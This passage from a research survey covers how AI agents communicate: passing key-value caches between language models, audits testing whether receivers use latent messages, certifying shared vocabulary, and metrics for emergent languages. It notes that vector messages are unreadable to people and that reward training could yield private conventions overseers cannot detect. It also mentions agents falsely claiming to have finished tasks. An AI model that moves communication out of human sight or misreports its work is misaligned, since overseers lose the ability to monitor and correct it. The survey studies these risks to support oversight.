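Language models can also communicate without producing any text. As a model processes text, each layer computes two vectors for every token, called a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. The model uses this cache to produce each new token. Normally, one agent writes a message, and the next agent builds its own cache by reading it. In some recent systems, the first agent passes its cache to the next agent instead of writing a message.

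Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a system of this kind called LatentMAS. It works as follows:

1. The first agent reads the problem. Instead of picking a word, it takes the vector from its last layer, adjusts it to resemble an input vector, and feeds it back in. It repeats this for up to 80 steps.
2. The system places the agent's cache in front of the next agent's cache, so the next agent can consult it as if it had processed the same material.
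3. Later agents do the same, and only the last one writes text.

In one version, the four agents are copies of the same model, acting as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and need no extra training. On nine tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, LatentMAS produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens than agents that exchanged text, and was about four times faster. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than the comparison systems, but the average gain over text was only 2.8% for the version with four agents in sequence.

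Different models can't use each other's caches directly. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to translate one model's cache and add it to another's, while both models stayed frozen. The receiving model's accuracy was 3.1% to 5.4% higher on average than with text messages. In one timing test with two very small models, answering took 445 milliseconds with the cache and 1,596 with text, of which 1,312 were spent writing the 80-token message.

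In another of their experiments, a model read some worked examples followed by a question. The researchers then deleted the part of the cache for the examples and kept only the part for the question. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples. The cached vectors for the question contained useful information from the examples that a person could not get from reading the question alone.

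### Does the receiver use the message?

A receiving agent might become more accurate without learning anything from the cache, because adding any cache could change how the agent works. Two audits tested this by giving the agent a cache from a different problem.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, first created a task in which the receiver needed information that only the sender had. The sender read four invented facts, each pairing two meaningless words, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about one of them. With LatentMAS and an eight-billion-parameter model, the receiver was always right. When the sender had read irrelevant facts, the receiver was right 23% to 25% of the time, about chance. When the receiver got a cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched that other question's facts.

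The results were different on ordinary maths and science tests, which the receiver could often solve alone. With Qwen3 models, swapping in a cache from the wrong problem changed accuracy by less than the 2.8-point gain that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from a different question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache for these questions but hardly used the content specific to each one.

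*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) splits the effect of LatentMAS on accuracy into two parts, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Model and test | Effect of any message, even from another problem | Additional effect of the right message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder maths problems | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |

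In the first row, a harmful effect and a helpful one nearly cancelled out, so the messages appear to have done almost nothing. The 5.17-point benefit is larger than Cheng and colleagues' results allow for the same model and test. Their estimate deserves more weight because it comes from five runs of 500 problems each, while Zhang and Emu used 100 problems.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the published version of Cache-to-Cache with their invented facts and detected no transfer. Its translating network had trained only on cases where both models read the same text, so it may never have learned to pass on information the receiver hadn't seen.

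Vector messages can carry content when agents need it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studied models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing word by word. The right message raised accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9% on an artificial task and from 72.6% to 80.8% on science questions. On the science questions, a message from another question lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

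These tests show that the receiver uses the content of the message, but they don't translate that content into words. Researchers can recognise an invented fact in the receiver's answer because they put it in the message. For an ordinary message, researchers could ask the receiver to describe the cache in words, replace the cache with that description and check whether the receiver's answers stay the same. If accuracy dropped, the description would have left something out.

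People can't read LatentMAS messages because they consist of numbers from inside a network. Unlike drifted English, the messages were not shaped by reward, and they come from models that learned from human text. Training the agents for reward while they exchanged vectors would add the usual pressure towards private conventions, without any words in which people might notice the change.

### The case for and against words

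Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that natural language is a poor fit for agents. A model has to compress its internal state into words, and many different states lead to the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the original state. The errors build up over a long exchange. They accept that natural language lets people follow the exchange and intervene, but they want models designed from the start to coordinate with each other.

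Words lose information, but the receiver seldom needs the sender's whole internal state. To pick up the right block, an agent only needs to know which block it is. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works on vector messages, reports that one token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal vector has room for more than 40,000. Zhou and colleagues measure the loss as a distance between internal states, which need not correspond to mistakes on the task. Some of the failures they cite, such as agents claiming to have finished a job they never did, might persist even if the agents exchanged vectors.

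Speed is a stronger argument for sending a cache, but Liu points out that it saves time only if preparing, transferring and inserting the cache takes less time than writing and reading the words. A 200-megabyte cache sent at 100 megabytes per second takes two seconds to transfer, longer than Fu and colleagues' small model needed to write its 80 tokens.

The main advantage of words is that others can use them too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) counts readability by bystanders among the benefits of a shared language. Text also works between models with different designs and owners, while sharing a cache usually requires the same model or a specially trained translator. Liu recommends natural language where people need to review messages, and suggests combining a short text with a more detailed vector message elsewhere. The text would then have to summarize the vectors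 accurately, which is hard to check.

### Certifying shared words

Agents that write ordinary English may still misunderstand each other. In an example from Schoenegger and colleagues, one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first agent means any case that raises a concern, but the second looks only for severe ones, and both believe they are following the same policy.

Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing words before agents rely on them:

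1. Both agents see the same events, such as posts on a website, and judge whether a term applies to each. They can answer yes, no or neutral.
2. A public record stores the answers so that others can check them.
3. Among the k events on which neither agent was neutral, the system counts the contradictions, where one agent answered yes and the other no.
4. It calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction, at a chosen level of confidence.
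5. If the bound is low enough, and the agents were seldom neutral, the term becomes certified. Important decisions may use only certified terms.

When there are no contradictions, the bound is

z² / (k + z²)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Certifying that two agents contradict each other at most 5% of the time therefore takes at least 52 events, even if they never disagree. The confidence applies to each term separately, so in a large vocabulary some unsuitable terms will pass by luck.

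In simulations with six colour words, agents whose meanings differed moderately contradicted each other 7.4% of the time overall and 2.1% of the time on certified words. On average, 2.6 of the six words passed certification. When the two agents had unrelated meanings, no word passed in 95 of 100 runs. When the researchers altered one agent's use of a word after certification, contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then fell back to about 2% once a new round of tests had removed the word.

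The researchers also trained two copies of a small language model to moderate content in different ways. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed certification, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Restricting the agents to the two certified terms reduced contradictions from 5.3% to 2.6%, but it also removed the words a moderator would need most. With two terms and 50 test events, 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions, so the improvement could be chance.

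The method certifies only single words, so agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" might still disagree on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer the test questions the same way they later use the words.

Agreement between two agents doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Two agents that both say "punk" for every child would pass the test with no contradictions. But the test works for any two parties that can judge the same events, so a person could replace one of the agents. A word would then pass only if the agent applied it to nearly the same things as that person.

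## What surveys of emergent language call unsolved

Research on emergent languages peaked before language models became common. Peters and colleagues reviewed 181 publications, of which 41 appeared in 2020, 33 in 2022 and 16 in 2023. They suggest that language models may have drawn researchers away, and that the field also lost its specialised workshops. The surveys agree that emergent languages rarely work outside the group of agents that invented them, but disagree about how to fix this and whether people need to be able to read the languages at all.

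### Testing agents with their training partners

Lazaridou and Baroni objected in 2020 that nearly all experiments tested agents with the partners they had trained with. A high score may then show only how well the agents have adapted to each other, or, in the paper's words, "how well they overfit their interlocutors". Their paper cites a study in which agents learned to cooperate without words, but the skill did not transfer easily to human partners because the agents had settled on habits that people don't share.

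Tests with unfamiliar partners, such as those on LAMARL's mixed teams, have since become more common, but the problem remains. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, still count failure with unseen partners among the main weaknesses of emergent languages. They call for benchmarks that measure how quickly an agent adapts to new teammates. They also suggest training every pair of agents i and j to reduce

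KL(p(mᵢ|s) ‖ p(mⱼ|s))

where p(m|s) is the probability that an agent sends message m in state s. But a group can reach zero with any code, as long as all its members use it. This would help a person only if one of the two distributions came from people.

Peters and colleagues point out that researchers have many measures of what messages mean but hardly any of syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. One reason may be that the agents' grammar is usually much simpler than that of human languages, so there is little syntax to measure. They also want more studies with human participants. Without these, researchers can find out how orderly an agent language is but not whether people understand it.

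### Topographic similarity

The best-known measure of order is topographic similarity. It rests on the idea that in a compositional code, similar objects have similar messages. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, found it in 26 of the 35 main studies they compared. A simple version works as follows:

1. For every pair of objects, count the attributes in which they differ.
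2. For the same pair, count the single-letter changes that turn one message into the other. A change can insert, delete or replace a letter.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

A score of 1 means the two lists rank the pairs identically. A negative score means similar objects tend to have dissimilar messages.

The world of two boxes and two circles has six pairs of objects. The table compares two of its 24 unambiguous codes. Code 2 uses ba for the blue box, bb for the blue circle, aa for the red box and ab for the red circle. Code 3 is the same except that it uses ab for the blue circle and bb for the red circle.

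| Pair | Attributes that differ | Letter changes in Code 2 | Letter changes in Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle, red box | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | **1** | **−0.5** |

The distances take only two values, so the rank correlation is the same as the ordinary one. Every column has an average of 4/3, which puts a distance of 1 one third below average and a distance of 2 two thirds above it. For Code 3, four pairs combine a 1 with a 2, and two pairs combine a 1 with a 1. The correlation is therefore

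[4 × (−1/3 × 2/3) + 2 × (−1/3 × −1/3)] ÷ [4 × (1/3)² + 2 × (2/3)²] = (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5

Every other code gets one of these two scores. Only two pairs of messages differ in both letters: aa with bb, and ab with ba. The eight compositional codes assign each pair to two objects that differ in both colour and shape, so they score 1. The other sixteen assign each pair to two objects that share a colour or a shape, so they score −0.5.

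Suppose a person's own convention is one of the eight compositional codes. The person gets every object wrong with five of the other seven codes and two of the four objects right with the remaining two, so the person can't reliably read any of the seven. The person averages one object in four right, both across all eight compositional codes and across the sixteen codes that score −0.5, so a high score doesn't help the person on average in this world.

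A readable code doesn't need a high score either. If the person's own convention were Code 3, the only fully readable code would score −0.5. Human languages also have features that lower the score. Bailey and colleagues note that "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound" mean nearly the same thing but look very different. Negation and words with two meanings, such as "bank", also lower the score, because they let similar sentences mean very different things. Bailey and colleagues still recommend topographic similarity as a standard measure, but they want versions that allow for synonyms and free word order.

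Topographic similarity also requires a list of the attributes that messages might describe, which is easy to write for coloured shapes but not for photographs. Two studies replaced the list with features from a vision network and found that topographic similarity poorly predicted how well agents communicated about new pictures.

Structure still helps a person who is willing to learn a code. The smallest world in the experiments of Ren and colleagues has 64 objects and 64 possible messages. If a learner knows that each letter position stands for one attribute, eight well-chosen examples are enough to work out the whole code, compared with 63 for an unstructured code. But the person needs examples in either case, and training agents for structure can't supply them. Bailey and colleagues describe a study that trained agents directly for a measure close to topographic similarity, but even this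 would not favour one compositional code over another.

### Carrying information and changing behaviour

Topographic similarity does not measure whether a listener uses the messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separated two conditions for communication, which Lazaridou and Baroni explain. Positive signalling means that messages carry information about what the speaker sees or does, and positive listening means that they change what the listener does. Signalling alone is not communication, because a speaker can describe everything it sees to a listener that ignores it.

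One measure of signalling, called speaker consistency, is the mutual information between the speaker's messages m and its actions a:

Σ P(a, m) · log₂ [P(a, m) / (P(a) · P(m))]

The sum covers every combination of action and message. It is zero if knowing the message does not help predict the action. A measure of listening, called instantaneous coordination, uses the same formula with the listener's next action in place of the speaker's.

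This measure of listening can mislead. Suppose two agents both see a light that is red half the time and green the other half. The speaker sends "x" for red and "y" for green. The listener opens a switch for red and closes it for green, without using the signals at all. The two combinations that occur, "x" with opening and "y" with closing, each have a probability of ½, so the formula gives

2 × ½ × log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit

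This is the highest possible value for two signals, even though the listener ignores them. The measure can also miss real listening, for example if the listener acts on a message several steps later.

A better test is to change the signal while the light stays the same. If the listener still opens the switch, the signal had no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues proposed a measure, the causal influence of communication, based on this kind of intervention. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, it was the only one of these measures that was both necessary and sufficient for positive listening.

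Removing the communication channel and seeing whether the agents do worse is less conclusive, because the channel also adds capacity to the network, which may have helped the agents learn even if they never communicated. The scrambled *Civilization* manual controlled for the same problem. Messages can also influence agents without benefiting them much. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, the messages affected how the agents moved but hardly improved their results.

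Even a message that carries information and changes behaviour may not mean the same thing to the speaker and the listener. Suppose a person whose own convention is Code 1 receives messages in Code 2. The person chooses a different object for each message, so the mutual information between message and choice is 2 bits, the maximum for four objects, but every choice is wrong. To detect this, researchers need to compare the person's choice with the object the speaker was describing, as the tests with human listeners did.

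Some proposed training goals have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues suggest training agents to send messages that have high mutual information with the state but vary little within any one state. They describe the limit on variation as a way to keep messages "concise and interpretable". All 24 codes satisfy both requirements perfectly, because each carries 2 bits about the object and always uses the same message for it. This goal would therefore not favour the code that a particular person can interpret.

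### What the work is for

How much this matters depends on what an invented language is for. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, divide the field's aims into three groups:

- **Internal goals** improve the research itself, for example through better measures and software.
- **Task-driven applications** solve practical problems, such as coordinating a team, producing training data for language models or communicating with people.
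- **Knowledge-driven applications** help explain human language, including how it began, how it changes and how children acquire it.

Boldt and Mortensen argue that most of these aims depend on the agents' language resembling human language in some way. Yet they found no study that explicitly set out to reproduce human language as a whole. Researchers usually study one property at a time, which makes the questions manageable but can hide how properties affect each other. For example, compositional codes can arise simply because each generation of agents learns imperfectly from the last. Researchers who keep the same agents throughout may therefore attribute compositionality to other causes, such as network size, and miss a more important one. Boldt and Mortensen want researchers to begin by defining what it would mean to reproduce human language.

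These aims require different kinds of resemblance. Code 2 would be a success in a study of how compositional structure arises, and messages with such structure might also be useful as training data. Yao and colleagues improved language models with untranslated messages from agents. But Code 2 would be useless for communicating with a person who uses Code 1.

Peters and colleagues describe an "Evolution-Acquisition Dilemma" for agents meant to communicate with people. The agents can evolve a code freely to fit their task or acquire one that stays close to human language. These options conflict when human language doesn't suit the task, for example when people use the same word for both boxes.

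### Do language models make invented languages unnecessary?

In 2020, agents' invented languages mostly consisted of single words or short sentences, while models trained on large amounts of text could already write fluently. Lazaridou and Baroni wanted to combine the two approaches, and asked researchers to use the progress in language models to make agents' languages easier to interpret. Since then, researchers have mostly started from a language model instead of an invented language, which raises the question of whether the invented language is still needed.

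Chen and colleagues give the main reasons to think it is not. A language model doesn't have to rediscover grammar by trial and error. It can work with a new partner because both already use the same human language. People can also read its messages. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, likewise notes that a human supervisor can read such messages without first decoding them. This is a considerable advantage because the translator that Levy and colleagues trained often added or changed details.

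Chen and colleagues summarise emergent languages as "interpretable but brittle and narrow". Discrete symbols are easier to examine than vectors, but "interpretable" is generous, since they write elsewhere in the survey that early invented codes were often uninterpretable.

Peters and colleagues defend invented languages by arguing that language models learn from the statistics of text. Such models may imitate language without learning what it is for, whereas agents in a game use messages because they need something from each other. This argument was stronger when language models learned only from text. Many now also learn from rewards, some in games or other environments where their words and actions have consequences. Peters and colleagues also cite studies that found the models' reasoning weak and fragile, but later models have made that evidence outdated.

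Bailey and colleagues think that emergent languages may have better prospects than language models for safe and interpretable AI. A language model learns to produce likely text, which need not be true, while agents that cooperate in a game lose reward if their messages are false or vague. But these agents learn to inform their training partners, and a person could still misunderstand them. Starting from a language model doesn't remove this risk, because training it together with a listener can also produce private meanings, as with "Mike has a hat".

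Their other arguments are stronger and give good reasons to study invented languages, but they concern aims other than making an invented code easier for a person to read. Most of the interesting recent results came from models with fewer than six million parameters, so researchers can do this work on an ordinary computer. Agents that start without a language can also show which conditions lead to compositional codes, while a language model has already learned compositional structure from human text. Bailey and colleagues hope that such findings will help future models learn from less data. By one estimate they cite, people learn language from 10,000 to 100,000 times less data than current language models.

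The case for starting with a language model is much stronger for the narrower goal of getting agents to use words as people do, because agents can learn which words people use for which things only from human examples.

Chen and colleagues recommend language models for planning and negotiation, and learned signals for moment-to-moment control, because a language model's messages may not match the state of the environment and may describe the same situation differently each time. Long messages are also too slow and expensive for large teams that must react quickly. In such a system, a person could read the plans but not the signals used to carry them out. The person would still need to test whether changing a plan changed what the agents did, as with robots that write plans for themselves.

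Vectors passed between language models are not yet a general substitute for words. Liu rates twelve methods for sending such vectors, and only two get the top mark for working across different kinds of models, both of which require training.

Communication also takes more than knowing a language. Two people who keep discussing the same unusual object often settle on a name for it, an agreement that psychologists call a conceptual pact. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that language-model agents that process images and text succeed in reference games without forming such pacts. Research on invented languages might help, since it studies how partners settle on conventions. But an agent that learned to form pacts with other agents could develop names that no person would recognise.
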